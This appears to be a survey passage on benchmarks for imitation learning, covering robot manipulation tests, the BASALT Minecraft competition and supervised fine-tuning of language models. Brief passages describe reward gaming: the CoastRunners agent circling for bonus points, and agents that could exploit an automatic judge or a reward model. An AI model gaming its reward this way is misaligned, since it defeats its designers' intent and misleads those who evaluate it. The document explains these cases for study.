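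Fei and colleagues used the software behind LIBERO-Plus to produce more than 20,000 varied demonstrations and trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on them. Its overall success rate rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. With changed camera positions it rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a changed starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. By October 2026, *ΔWAM* reported 87.8% overall for its model, with π0.5 about two points behind.

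A better test of broad training data is a change that the training did not target. SmolVLA-LP's results are mixed. With ten actions at a time, it succeeds in 61% of episodes with Ide and colleagues' moved targets, against 37% for SmolVLA. LIBERO-Plus also moves targets, so part of this gain comes from training on the kind of change being tested. Adding two irrelevant words to the instruction lowered SmolVLA-LP's success rate by 76 points and SmolVLA's by only 32, so the extra training did not make the model robust to every change.

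The opposite experiment, narrowing the data, gives clearer evidence. Ide and colleagues trained π0.5 further on scripted demonstrations of single tasks from the usual positions. In one task, its score on the standard test stayed at 100%, but its success with a moved target fell from 93% to 35%. The loss was much smaller, 6.6 points on average, when the extra training used LIBERO's own human demonstrations. Narrow cloning can evidently erase robustness that a model already had without lowering its standard score.

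The training data also has to vary in the right way. Kim and colleagues compared two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, one trained on four times as many tasks as the other. Paraphrased instructions lowered the success of both by about 33 points, presumably because the additional tasks didn't give the objects additional names. Robustness to one kind of change doesn't guarantee robustness to another. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), the model with the best LIBERO-Plus score, 85.3%, ranked only fourth on paraphrases, though some results in that comparison are provisional.

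### Colosseum V2

Colosseum V2, from May 2026, builds the changes into a new set of 28 tasks, from lifting a cube to threading with two arms. Its 19 perturbations alter the images, the instruction, and the objects' sizes and positions. Its simulator runs many scenes in parallel, which makes it practical to run 200 episodes for every combination of task and perturbation. A motion planner with access to the exact state of the scene produces the 100 demonstrations for each task.

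Morgan and colleagues trained two kinds of cloned policy on them. ACT, the action-chunking method, learned from scratch, while π0.5 had extensive earlier training. Without perturbations, ACT succeeded in 29% of one-armed and 45% of two-armed episodes, compared with 21% and 13% for π0.5. When the images changed, ACT's success rate fell by an average of about 29 percentage points and π0.5's by 8 to 10.

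Morgan and colleagues read this as a trade-off between skill at the demonstrated tasks and robustness. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because a model with a low success rate has fewer points to lose. A drop from 20% to 10% halves a model's success rate, while a drop from 80% to 70% reduces it by an eighth. Paraphrases lowered the two-armed π0.5 policy's success rate by 24 points, which was 64% of its success rate without them.

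ACT's score fell by less than one point when the instructions were paraphrased, probably because it ignores them, as OpenVLA-OFT did on LIBERO's Object suite. If paraphrasing had been the only test, ACT would have looked like the more robust model. To avoid that mistake, Colosseum V2 also gives the robot random words, another task's instruction or no instruction. A policy that follows instructions should fail when given another task's instruction, so a large drop on that test is a good sign.

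### The Imitator Game

In all these tests, the robot gets its task from a sentence. In *The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, August 2026), the robot instead watches a video of a person and has to achieve the same goal in its own scene. The test has four levels, based on how much that scene differs from the video. The table illustrates them with a person making tea from a tea bag. The last two columns give success rates in per cent on a physical robot, after training on other tasks and then on ten demonstrations of each test task. XSkill learns a representation of skills that people and robots share, and the other three models are π0.5, ACT and Diffusion Policy.

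| Level | The robot's scene | Tea example | XSkill | Average of the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Same objects in the same places | The same tea bag | 53 | 38 |
| L1 | Same objects, rearranged | The tea bag is elsewhere | 57 | 36 |
| L2 | Another object of the same kind | Loose tea leaves | 56 | 33 |
| L3 | An object that works differently | Matcha powder, which needs mixing | 29 | 29 |

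For each of these episodes, a human evaluator watched the human video next to two robot videos from the same starting scene, without knowing the level or which models had produced the robot videos. The evaluator decided whether each robot had succeeded, rated each imitation from 0 to 10 and chose the better one. Hiding the level matters because evaluators might mark a scene more generously if they knew it was hard.

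Zhou, Cai and colleagues conclude that performance collapses at L3, but the table shows a collapse only for XSkill. The other three models decline gradually, and their average drops by just four points between L2 and L3. Each task has only one substitution per level, so the L3 result depends on very few objects.

Simulated tests covered nine models in 15 variants. On five tasks from the training data, the best variant of ACT succeeded in 81% of episodes and π0.5 in 73%. On five tasks absent from the training data, no model exceeded 13%. Ten demonstrations of each new task raised π0.5 to 80%, or 85% after training on the benchmark's other tasks.

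*RoboDemo* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, November 2026) raised the score on the familiar tasks to 90.7%. Its policy keeps one memory of the demonstration video and another of what the robot has done so far. On the unfamiliar tasks it scored only 11.5%, and most of that came from folding a box, which it did in 47.5% of episodes. It averaged 2.5% on the other four tasks. Another model, Zero-WAM, scored 22.0% on the unfamiliar tasks.

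The high score on familiar tasks is weak evidence that a robot can imitate people. Ma and colleagues replaced the human video with a recording of a robot from the training data, and success was essentially the same, 90.0% against 89.5% in the matching experiment. The levels' order of difficulty also doesn't hold in simulation. When training covered all 50 tasks, their policy succeeded more often on L3 (81.8% of episodes) than on L2 (75.8%), perhaps because the training data already contained each substitution. Only the unfamiliar tasks test whether a robot can work out a purpose from a video, and success on them is still low. The best results are Zero-WAM's 22.0% in simulation and the 29% that XSkill reached on a physical robot in tests by Zhou, Cai and colleagues.

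### Physical robots and the number of trials

A perturbed simulation doesn't necessarily predict the performance of physical robots better than an ordinary one. In another simulator, Ide and colleagues found that scores with changed positions agreed with real-robot rankings exactly as well as the standard scores did. Morgan and colleagues repeated five tasks on a real arm under seven conditions. The simulated success rates explained about half of the variation in the real ones, but the relative effects of the perturbations matched more closely.

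Success rates on physical robots are hard to compare between laboratories because their robots, tables and objects differ. RoboArena, a network of laboratories that test general-purpose robot policies, therefore compares policies in pairs. An evaluator chooses a task, runs two policies from similar starting conditions without knowing which is which, and records the better one. Both policies face the same scene, so a difficult kitchen puts them at the same disadvantage. RoboArena then combines evaluators' choices from many sites into a ranking, much as Christiano and colleagues turned choices between clips into scores.

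The number of trials limits what any physical test can show. Suppose a robot succeeds in 40 of 50 trials. Its measured success rate is 0.8, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{50}} \approx 0.057$$

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either way, from 69% to 91%. A more exact method, the Wilson interval, gives 67% to 89%. A second robot with 35 successes in 50 could easily be just as good.

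Ma and colleagues ran 50 trials per condition on a humanoid robot that sorts small objects into a rack. Success fell from 90% to 76% with a new background and to 46% with new lighting. The lighting clearly had an effect, but the background may not have, since the 95% interval for its drop runs from about zero to 28 points. Morgan and colleagues ran only 20 trials per condition, so a measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of 22 points either way.

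Ranking two policies takes many more trials than most studies on physical robots run. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between true success rates of 70% and 80%, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 290 trials of each policy. Distinguishing 75% from 80% takes about 1,100 trials of each. Separating the two best LIBERO scores, 98.2% and 98.6%, would take about 15,000 episodes per model. With paired comparisons, about 190 judgements are enough if evaluators prefer the better policy 60% of the time, and about 30 if they prefer it 75% of the time.

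These calculations treat every trial as independent, but repeated trials of one task are not. Ide and colleagues checked this on LIBERO-Plus, where many variants come from the same original task. Removing the stray text appeared to reverse the ranking of π0.5 and SmolVLA-LP on the Object tasks, but the reversal was no longer statistically reliable once the calculation allowed for the small number of original tasks. A researcher who can run 500 trials will therefore usually learn more from 50 tasks with ten trials each than from ten tasks with 50 trials each.

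## BASALT, where people judge tasks that have no reward function

BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) uses human judges because a program can't easily check, for example, whether a waterfall is beautiful. The judges compare videos of agents playing Minecraft, a video game in which players explore and build in a world made of blocks. BASALT ran as a competition in 2021 and 2022, and the organisers supplied a cloned policy as the baseline both years.

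### The argument for human judges

Shah and colleagues begin their 2021 proposal for the competition by arguing that a designer's reward is at best rough evidence of what the designer wants, but reinforcement learning treats it as the complete definition. In the boat-racing game *CoastRunners*, an agent trained on the score circled endlessly to collect bonus items and never finished the race. People can also convey what they want through demonstrations, comparisons and corrections.

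Methods that learn from such feedback need a test in which the feedback matters. On the usual benchmarks, the environment often reveals the goal, as when a constant reward is enough to keep Hopper upright. Shah and colleagues chose Minecraft because its players pursue many different goals, so an agent that only tries to survive or seek novelty has no particular reason to build a house in the style of the nearest village.

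The BASALT tasks have no programmed reward, only a short description in English. People judge the results because almost any automatic score would require the formal definition that the tasks deliberately lack. If somebody wrote a program that could recognise a good waterfall, participants could train on its output, and the task would become ordinary reinforcement learning.

### The tasks and the cloned baseline

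The table describes the four tasks. The average lengths of the human demonstrations come from recordings made for the 2022 competition, which Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) describe in *BEDD*.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Average demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| FindCave | Find a natural cave, starting on a plain | 60 seconds |
| MakeWaterfall | Pour water in the mountains to make a beautiful waterfall, then take a scenic picture of it | 84 seconds |
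| CreateVillageAnimalPen | Build a pen next to a village house and lure a pair of farm animals into it | 119 seconds |
| BuildVillageHouse | Build a house in the style of the village without damaging the village | 391 seconds |

Minecraft has no camera, so the agent "takes a picture" by throwing a snowball (in 2021) or ending the episode (in 2022), and the judges look at the agent's view at that moment. Each demonstration records the game image together with the player's key presses and mouse movements 20 times per second.

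The 2021 baseline learned to walk up to waterfalls, presumably to photograph them, but it usually didn't make one. Shah and colleagues suspect the reason is that pouring water is such a small fraction of the recorded actions. An 84-second demonstration has 1,680 steps. Suppose the player pours water in one of them, and the policy gives that action a probability of 0.001. That step adds 6.9/1,680, or about 0.004, to the average cloning loss, but an agent that doesn't pour the water fails the task.

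Participants could use any method, including hand-written rules, and any kind of human feedback. They could not extract information from the game, such as whether the agent was standing in a village, because a real-world system has no such access. To check for cheating, the organisers retrained the leading entries from the submitted code, with up to four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback.

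### From pairs of videos to a score

A judge reads the task description, watches two agents attempt the task from the same starting point, and decides which did better. TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft uses for online games, turns these judgements into a rating for each agent and an estimate of how uncertain that rating is. An agent's rating rises more when it beats a highly rated agent than when it beats a weak one, and uncertain ratings change more after each comparison. The organisers used the uncertainties to choose which pair of agents to compare next.

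The judges made thousands of comparisons in 2021, but ratings were still typically uncertain by about 0.7 points (one standard deviation), according to Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*.

Each task has its own ratings. Before averaging them, the organisers converted a rating x into

$$\frac{x-\mu}{\max(\sigma,\,1)}$$

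where μ is the mean of the ratings on that task and σ is their standard deviation. Dividing by σ keeps a task with widely spread ratings from dominating the average. The floor of 1 prevents the opposite problem, in which a task where all agents perform alike produces large differences out of noise.

The house task shows why the floor was necessary. All the agents did about equally badly, and their ratings had a standard deviation of only about 0.09. The best entry was 0.18 above the mean and the eventual overall winner was 0.06 below it, a gap of 0.24 that is small compared with the uncertainty of 0.7. The floor keeps the gap at 0.24, whereas dividing by 0.09 would have increased it to about 2.7, slightly more than the largest lead in the competition, which was the winner's on the waterfall task.

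### The 2021 results

About 300 people registered, and ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. The table gives their normalised scores.

| Team | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIROS | 0.67 | −0.23 | 2.81 | 0.15 | −0.06 |
| obsidian | 0.61 | 1.07 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| NotYourRL | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.13 | 1.59 | 0.03 |
| mina | 0.05 | 0.80 | −0.71 | −0.08 | 0.18 |
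| yamato.kataoka | −0.10 | −0.17 | 0.00 | −0.24 | 0.00 |
| Reforcos_de_Minecraft | −0.17 | −0.60 | 0.18 | −0.25 | −0.03 |
| UEF | −0.19 | −0.19 | −0.49 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.21 | −0.26 | −0.43 | −0.04 | −0.12 |
| chrischongtt | −0.30 | −0.60 | −0.32 | −0.20 | −0.06 |
| Granite | −0.41 | 0.10 | −0.61 | −1.12 | 0.00 |
| PA-P | −0.49 | −0.36 | −0.76 | −0.79 | −0.05 |

KAIROS won because of its score on one task. On the other three it averaged −0.05, against 0.74 for obsidian and 0.69 for NotYourRL. Its win also depended on the scoring formula. If the organisers had divided by the actual standard deviation on every task, obsidian would have won and KAIROS would have come fourth.

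The KAIROS agent combined learned parts with hand-written rules. The team labelled about 82,000 images to train a classifier that recognises features such as caves, water and mountains. A cloned policy, trained only on the demonstrators' movements, walked the agent to a promising place. Hand-written rules switched the agent from one stage to the next and carried out steps the team couldn't get it to learn from the recordings. In the cave task, for instance, a rule ended the episode once the classifier detected with high confidence that the agent was inside a cave.

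Obsidian used no extra labels and learned only by imitation. Its method, IQ-Learn, is a form of inverse reinforcement learning that also learns from the agent's own play. The policy had a memory, which helped it stay nearby after pouring the water in the waterfall task instead of walking off. Like Toyer and colleagues with MAGICAL, the team deleted the recorded steps in which the player did nothing.

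These rankings are quite uncertain. If each task rating has an uncertainty of 0.7 and the errors are independent, a four-task average has an uncertainty of about 0.35, and the difference between two averages has an uncertainty of about 0.5. The 0.12-point gap between KAIROS and NotYourRL is well within the noise. Shah and colleagues accept in their retrospective that a new evaluation could reorder the top three. The cloning baseline's lead over the three lowest teams is also too small to distinguish from noise. KAIROS's lead of 0.88 over the baseline is probably real, since it is about 1.8 times the uncertainty in the difference.

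No agent made much progress on the house-building task. Even in FindCave, which was meant to be the easiest task, the best agents succeeded far less often than people do.

### A reward model that predicted preferences and didn't help

NotYourRL had planned to combine demonstrations with a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons of clips, as Ibarz and colleagues had done. The team ran short of time, so it replaced the human judgements with automatic labels. These always ranked clips from human demonstrations above clips from the agent, and clips from the agent above clips of random behaviour. They also ranked later parts of an episode above earlier parts, assuming that most progress comes near the end.

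The reward model predicted these labels with more than 80% accuracy on all four tasks. Training on its scores produced no visible improvement, so the team submitted the agent trained by imitation alone.

A network can predict these labels accurately without knowing anything about the task. If it can tell smooth human camera movements from an agent's jerky ones, it gets every comparison between a person and an agent right, whether or not the clip shows a waterfall. Much of the reward model's training was therefore the same as that of GAIL's classifier, which learns to separate the expert from the learner. The reward model could reward looking human without rewarding the action that completes the task.

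So the result is a reason not to judge a reward model by its accuracy. It is little evidence of whether preferences are better or worse than demonstrations, because no person expressed a preference. None of the other top teams used live human feedback in 2021 either.

### 2022, with a pretrained Minecraft player

By the second competition, OpenAI had released VPT (video pretraining), a network that learned Minecraft by cloning the players in online videos. These videos don't show which keys the players pressed, so OpenAI first used recordings by paid players to train another network to infer the actions. The new cloning baseline was VPT, further trained by cloning the BASALT demonstrations for each task separately.

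Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* that all the entries could now find their way around the world. The entries differed mainly in whether they could place blocks and act coherently. The table shows the normalised scores of five of the teams, the baseline, two expert human players and a random agent.

| Agent | Average | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
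|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | 2.43 | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 |
| Human 1 | 2.17 | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| GoUp | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 |
| UniTeam | 0.13 | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| voggite | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 |
| Cloning baseline | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 |
| KAIROS | −0.36 | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | −0.38 | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 |
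| Random | −1.35 | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 |

GoUp, the winner, again combined learning with rules. A fine-tuned VPT moved the agent around, and detectors trained on about 26,000 labelled images identified caves, animals, mountain tops and flat ground. Scripts handled the remaining parts of the tasks. To build a house, the agent followed fixed sequences of actions for the pillars, walls and door, using the game image to correct its direction.

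UniTeam's agent copied the demonstrators directly. It used VPT to turn the last few frames into a list of numbers, found the most similar moment in the demonstrations, and repeated what the player had done next. It searched again when the two situations diverged, or after 128 steps. Gavenski and Rodrigues had almost matched the Hopper expert with a similar lookup, but every BASALT episode takes place in a new landscape. UniTeam had the best score on the cave task, which mostly requires walking and looking, but scored close to zero on the three building tasks. *Zero-shot Imitation Policy via Search in Demonstration Dataset* (2024), a later paper on the same agent, notes that it still beat every other learned entry on three of the four tasks.

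Voggite improved the cloning baseline. The team gave rare actions more weight in training, which addresses the problem of the one step in 1,680. It also wrote rules for what the agent should do after an action that marks a new stage, such as climbing down and looking for a view after pouring the water. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) attributes the need for this help to VPT's short memory, which hinders it from carrying out long plans. With these changes, the waterfall score rose from −0.23 to 0.43 and the cave score from −0.43 to 0.21, but the pen score did not improve.

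The best agent scored far below the human players, by 1.4 to 1.7 points on average. The cloning baseline scored about a point higher than random behaviour and outscored three of the eleven teams in the published ranking.

Two of those three had tried to learn from people's preferences. KAIROS, which had changed its method, combined IQ-Learn with a reward model trained on comparisons between videos of its agent. KABasalt started with imitation and planned to continue with a reward model. Both teams' averages were within 0.06 points of the baseline's, so neither method clearly helped or hurt.

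The limits on training made this a hard test for learning from preferences. Retraining allowed at most ten hours of human feedback across all four tasks, while imitation methods had hundreds of hours of recordings ready to use. The competition's own judges took about five minutes per pair of videos, and at that rate ten hours yield about 117 comparisons, or 29 per task. Shorter clips would yield more, but Christiano and colleagues had used 700 comparisons for much simpler robots. KABasalt also spent much of its effort making VPT work with existing reinforcement learning software.

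### A fixed leaderboard

TrueSkill ratings are meaningful only within the group of agents that the judges compared. KAIROS won in 2021 with an average of 0.67 and GoUp won in 2022 with 0.73, but the increase doesn't show that agents improved, because the opponents and judges had changed. The cloning baseline's rating fell from −0.21 to −0.32, even though the 2022 baseline started from a network that could already play the game.

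BEDD, the BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset, is meant to give later researchers a fixed set of agents to compare with. It contains 26 million image-action pairs from 361 hours of human play, and 3,049 human comparisons among 17 agents: the entries from 13 teams in 2022, the cloning baseline, the random agent and two human players. A researcher with a new agent records it in 11 prescribed worlds per task and has people compare the videos with the stored ones. The researcher doesn't need to rerun the old agents or repeat the old comparisons. The rules require that the agent see only the game image, that nobody modify the environment, and that people make the final judgement.

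The savings are limited. Milani and colleagues report in *BEDD* that the comparisons cost $14,849, or $4.87 each. Each of the 17 agents appeared in about 360 comparisons, so evaluating a new agent with the same number would cost roughly $1,750. In 2021, Shah and colleagues had expected to spend about $100 per submission. Some of the difference is avoidable, because the organisers paid judges for 15 minutes per comparison and they needed only about five.

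Even with a fixed leaderboard, the judges can also change. People who have watched the agents of 2026 may be less patient with those of 2022. Shah and colleagues said from the start that a repeated evaluation should give similar results but not identical numbers. Each new entry also changes the group's mean and spread, and therefore everyone's normalised scores, so researchers should compare the original TrueSkill ratings.

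The demonstrations have flaws that matter for cloning. BEDD reports a success rate of 95%, but it counts a recording as a success if the player ended it, whatever the result. One cave recording ends after less than two seconds, probably because of a misclick. In 67 others, the player finds a cave, explores it and goes looking for more instead of stopping. Such recordings are rare, but a policy cloned from them would learn to end the episode at the wrong moment.

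Human judges can also explain a score, which reveals details that a single success rate would not. Besides choosing the better video, each judge answered several questions about it and wrote at least 100 characters of justification. The answers show that GoUp made waterfalls nearly as often as the human players did, but chose worse places for them and took worse pictures. In FindCave, it reached areas where caves were likely but often failed to find one, which suggests that its cave detector was the weak part.

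### Noise, slow feedback and few participants

The main difficulty with human judging is that it produces little information when agents are similar. In 2021, judges called 80% of the comparisons a draw. In 2022, draws fell to between 28% and 44%, depending on the task, but Milani and colleagues caution that this may be because crowd workers replaced a small group of contractors as judges. The organisers discarded 417 low-quality answers from the crowd workers, whose written justifications greatly helped in spotting them.

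*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) reports the same trade-off for an agent that follows instructions in many video games. It describes human evaluation as its most general method but also its slowest and most expensive. Five people typically judged each video, all with at least 16 hours of experience in the game.

Slow scoring makes it hard to develop an agent. A participant who changes a setting can't tell whether the agent has improved without having people judge new videos. During the 2021 competition, participants had to compare each other's agents for a public leaderboard, but it never collected enough judgements, and the final ranking was completely different from the leaderboard's. The 2022 competition added an introductory task, making a diamond shovel, which had an ordinary reward, so that beginners could at least practise with the software.

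These difficulties probably kept people away. The sister competition MineRL Diamond, which has a programmed reward, drew 1,190 submissions, compared with 271 for BASALT in 2021. Only about five BASALT teams did more than modify or extend the supplied cloning code. In 2022 submissions rose to 504, though Milani and colleagues attribute the growth partly to the introductory task and to less experienced teams. With so few independent attempts, a method's ranking depends heavily on who tried it and how much time they had.

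### Whether hand-written rules defeat the purpose

In both years, the winning agent relied on rules that its designers had written for these particular tasks. That seems to undermine a test of learning from human feedback. The tasks may be short enough to script, and if so, a high score doesn't show whether a method would also work on longer or less predictable tasks.

The organisers allowed such rules on purpose. In the proposal, Shah and colleagues argue that people face no restrictions on how they build AI systems in the real world, where they can write rules for a known task, so the competition shouldn't impose any either. A ban would also require the organisers to decide which shortcuts count as rules, a problem that takes up much effort in other competitions. The organisers hoped that requiring four different tasks would make scripting unattractive, and they expected good performance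 to require better methods of learning from people.

The results went against that expectation. Scripts built the only convincing houses in 2022, and GoUp beat every learned entry on three tasks. The reply still holds for judging which agent does the task best. It is weaker for using the ranking to compare learning methods, because a gap between GoUp and the cloning baseline mostly reflects how much work GoUp's programmers did. Those programmers also labelled thousands of images, a kind of human feedback that the baseline never received.

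Milani and colleagues dealt with the conflict by awarding separate research prizes to UniTeam, KABasalt and KAIROS. Two of the three had scored below the cloning baseline. The learned entries in BEDD, especially UniTeam, are better suited to a fair comparison of learning methods than the overall winner.

### Automatic judges

*BEDD* also proposes automated evaluation as a quick check during development that would not replace human judges. Vision-language models, which take images or video together with text, are the obvious candidates. *MineStudio* (2024), a software package for building Minecraft agents, already includes a tool that uses one to analyse videos of the agent's attempts.

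These judges are more reliable on some questions than on others. In *State World Models* (2026), a model answered two fixed questions about short game clips. It agreed with the human majority on 91% of clips for one question and 86% for the other, while people agreed with each other 90% and 81% of the time. *SWE-Game* (2026) set a harder task, checking whether computer-written games worked as intended. A model that watched videos reached 78% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on defective features), against 93% for checks that ran the game's code. The model's scores for visual quality followed human ratings fairly closely, with a correlation of 0.83.

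A model could therefore probably detect whether a BASALT agent has made a waterfall, and its rating of how the waterfall looks might be useful. But if a participant trained an agent against such a judge, the agent might find images that the model rates highly and people don't. Final scores would still need human judges, at least as a check.

Other benchmarks avoid the problem by choosing goals that a program can verify. In *MineExplorer* (2026), a language model designs Minecraft scenes in which the agent must complete several tasks in order, with milestones to measure its progress. This makes scoring fast and repeatable, but milestones can't measure whether a house matches its village.

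### How agents do in 2026

Researchers were still using the BASALT tasks in October 2026. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent called Mirror on them. In Mirror, a video model generates a short video of what a skilled player would see next, and a second network infers the key presses and mouse movements that would produce it. The video model has 14 billion parameters and was trained on 2,946 hours of Minecraft play and then on the BASALT demonstrations, without access to the players' actions.

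The second network learned from scratch through its own play. When it pressed the wrong key, it still learned what that key does, and the video model made a new plan from wherever the agent had ended up. Five hours of play were enough to train it. Ryu and colleagues also tested a version whose second network learned from players' recorded actions instead of its own play.

The table gives success rates in per cent, based on fixed criteria instead of human judgement. An agent passes FindCave if it enters a cave or ravine. It passes MakeWaterfall if it pours the water and ends the episode with the waterfall in view.

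| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT cloning baseline | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| KAIROS (2022) | 27 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| UniTeam | 64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GoUp | 36 | 36 | 18 | 91 |
| Best of four vision-language-action models | 45 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mirror, own practice | 82 | 36 | 0 | 0 |
| Mirror, recorded actions | 91 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| Human players | 95 | 100 | 95 | 100 |

Mirror is nearly as good as people at finding caves, but no learned agent has built an acceptable pen or house. Four years after VPT, only scripts have succeeded at those two tasks.

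With 11 test worlds per task, each episode changes the success rate by 9 percentage points. Mirror succeeded in 9 of 11 (82%), with a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 95%. Its lead over the cloning baseline, which found 3 caves, is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over UniTeam, which found 7, could be. The two versions of Mirror differ by only one cave and one waterfall.

Both networks in the version trained on recorded actions learned only from recordings, with no reward and no practice, so it is a cloned policy except for its two-part design. It found 10 caves, while the ordinary cloned policy found 3. As on LIBERO, the usual baseline performed far below what supervised learning from demonstrations can achieve, although here the better policy also had a far larger network and broader pretraining.

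Ryu and colleagues believe Mirror is the first agent to complete MakeWaterfall through learned behaviour alone. The 2021 retrospective casts some doubt on this, since it describes how obsidian's agent, which learned by imitation, made a waterfall, stayed near it and then ended the task. That agent had a simpler set of actions, so the two achievements aren't equal.

For FindCave, the fixed criteria agree well with the 2022 human judges. Both rank UniTeam first, GoUp second, and KAIROS and the cloning baseline behind them. The two kinds of score diverge where quality matters. GoUp built a house in 91% of episodes and the human players in all of them, but the judges rated GoUp's houses more than a point below the human players' houses. On the animal pen, UniTeam and KAIROS both have a success rate of zero, but the judges saw enough partial progress to place UniTeam 0.43 points ahead.

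The criterion for MakeWaterfall also omits the words "beautiful" and "scenic", which appear in the task description. An agent would pass if it emptied its bucket over the nearest ledge and turned to face the water. To judge whether Mirror's waterfalls are any good, people would have to compare its videos with the ones stored in BEDD.

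## Language models, where the cloned baseline is supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning applied to a language model. A developer takes a network that has already learned to continue text from the internet, collects prompts with good answers, and trains the network to reproduce those answers. The state is the prompt plus the answer so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. For a prompt x and a demonstrated answer y, the loss is

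$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where y with the subscript <t stands for the tokens before position t. This is the cloning loss from the driving example, summed over the tokens of one answer instead of averaged over many pairs. Errors can compound here too, because the model's own tokens become part of the state for its later predictions.

The fine-tuned model is usually both the baseline and the starting point for methods that learn from human preferences. The comparison then measures what the extra training adds to the clone, whereas a comparison between GAIL and a clone is between two separately trained policies.

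### InstructGPT and its cloned baseline

The best-known early comparison comes from OpenAI. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, started from GPT-3, a model that could continue text but often ignored instructions. They hired about 40 contractors, whose demonstrations on about 13,000 prompts trained the cloned model. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers each. Four answers give 6 pairwise comparisons and nine give 36. A reward model learned from these, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the cloned model to maximise

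$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{clone}}(y \mid x)}$$

where r is the reward model's score. The second term penalises answers that have become much more probable than they were under the clone, and β sets the size of the penalty. The final models, called InstructGPT, also received some further training on ordinary text.

Human judges ranked plain GPT-3 lowest, then GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt, then the cloned model, and the preference-trained InstructGPT models highest. At the largest size, they preferred InstructGPT's answers to the clone's about 73% of the time. Contractors who had supplied no training data gave similar rankings, so InstructGPT had not just learned the preferences of the people who trained it.

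The result shows that adding comparisons to the demonstrations helped, but not that comparisons are a better use of contractors' time than more demonstrations, because InstructGPT was trained on both and the clone did not receive an equal amount of extra demonstrations.

The clone was at least well trained. Its validation loss was lowest after one pass through the data, but Ouyang and colleagues continued for 16 passes because this improved both the reward model's scores and the human ratings. Park and Levine later found the same pattern in robot policies. If Ouyang and colleagues had stopped at the lowest loss, InstructGPT's lead would have looked larger. They also used the reward model to choose the final version of the clone, so the baseline depended partly on the human comparisons used to train the reward model.

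The choice of demonstrations also mattered. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 separately on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using about a million examples from each. Judges preferred these models' answers over those of the model cloned from contractors' demonstrations only 27% to 30% of the time. The public collections contain many classification and short-answer questions, whereas customers mostly wanted help with writing and brainstorming.

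### Asserting what only the demonstrator knew

One objection to cloning applies even when the clone fits its demonstrations perfectly. The essay *Behavior Cloning is Miscalibrated* argues that a clone copies how confident the demonstrator sounds without having the demonstrator's knowledge. Let z be something that the demonstrator knows and the model doesn't. The best possible clone then follows

$$\pi(a \mid o) = \sum_z p(z \mid o)\,\pi^*(a \mid o, z)$$

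This is the same as guessing z and then answering as if the guess were a fact. Suppose a demonstrator can answer 95 of 100 questions and admits ignorance on the other five. A clone that knows only 60 of the answers will still answer about 95 questions, so at least 35 of its answers are guesses, all worded as confidently as the demonstrator's. If the model knows more than the demonstrator, it instead asks for information it doesn't need.

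Reinforcement learning can correct this if the reward penalises wrong answers. With 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know", answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right. If wrong answers scored 0 instead, any guess with a chance of being right would have a higher expected score than abstaining, and reinforcement learning would make the problem worse. The essay warns that a flawed reward brings problems of its own.

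The mathematics is sound, but the essay doesn't measure how much this effect contributes to the facts that language models make up. InstructGPT's results don't settle the question either. The model added unsupported information in 21% of answers on tasks such as summarising, against 41% for GPT-3, but that comparison leaves out the supervised fine-tuned clone. The tasks also supply all the facts needed, so the demonstrator has no private knowledge for the clone to copy.

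Some evidence counts against the claim that cloning generally makes models less truthful. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on worked solutions to maths problems, and its score on HaluEval, a truthfulness test, rose from 55% to 73%. But these solutions contain few facts that the model could not derive. A direct test would compare fine-tuning on facts the model can already produce with fine-tuning on facts it can't.

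### Why practice helps when it adds no new judgements

In preference training, all of the reward model's information about human preferences comes from the recorded comparisons. The reward model then scores the new answers that the policy generates during training, and people add no further information. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, therefore ask why anyone should use a reward model at all.

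The alternative is to train the policy directly on the comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) scores an answer by how much its log-probability has changed since the start of training, and trains the policy to score the preferred answer above the rejected one. Swamy and colleagues prove that this route and the longer one through a reward model lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, which include perfect optimisation and a reward model that can represent exactly the same scores as the policy.

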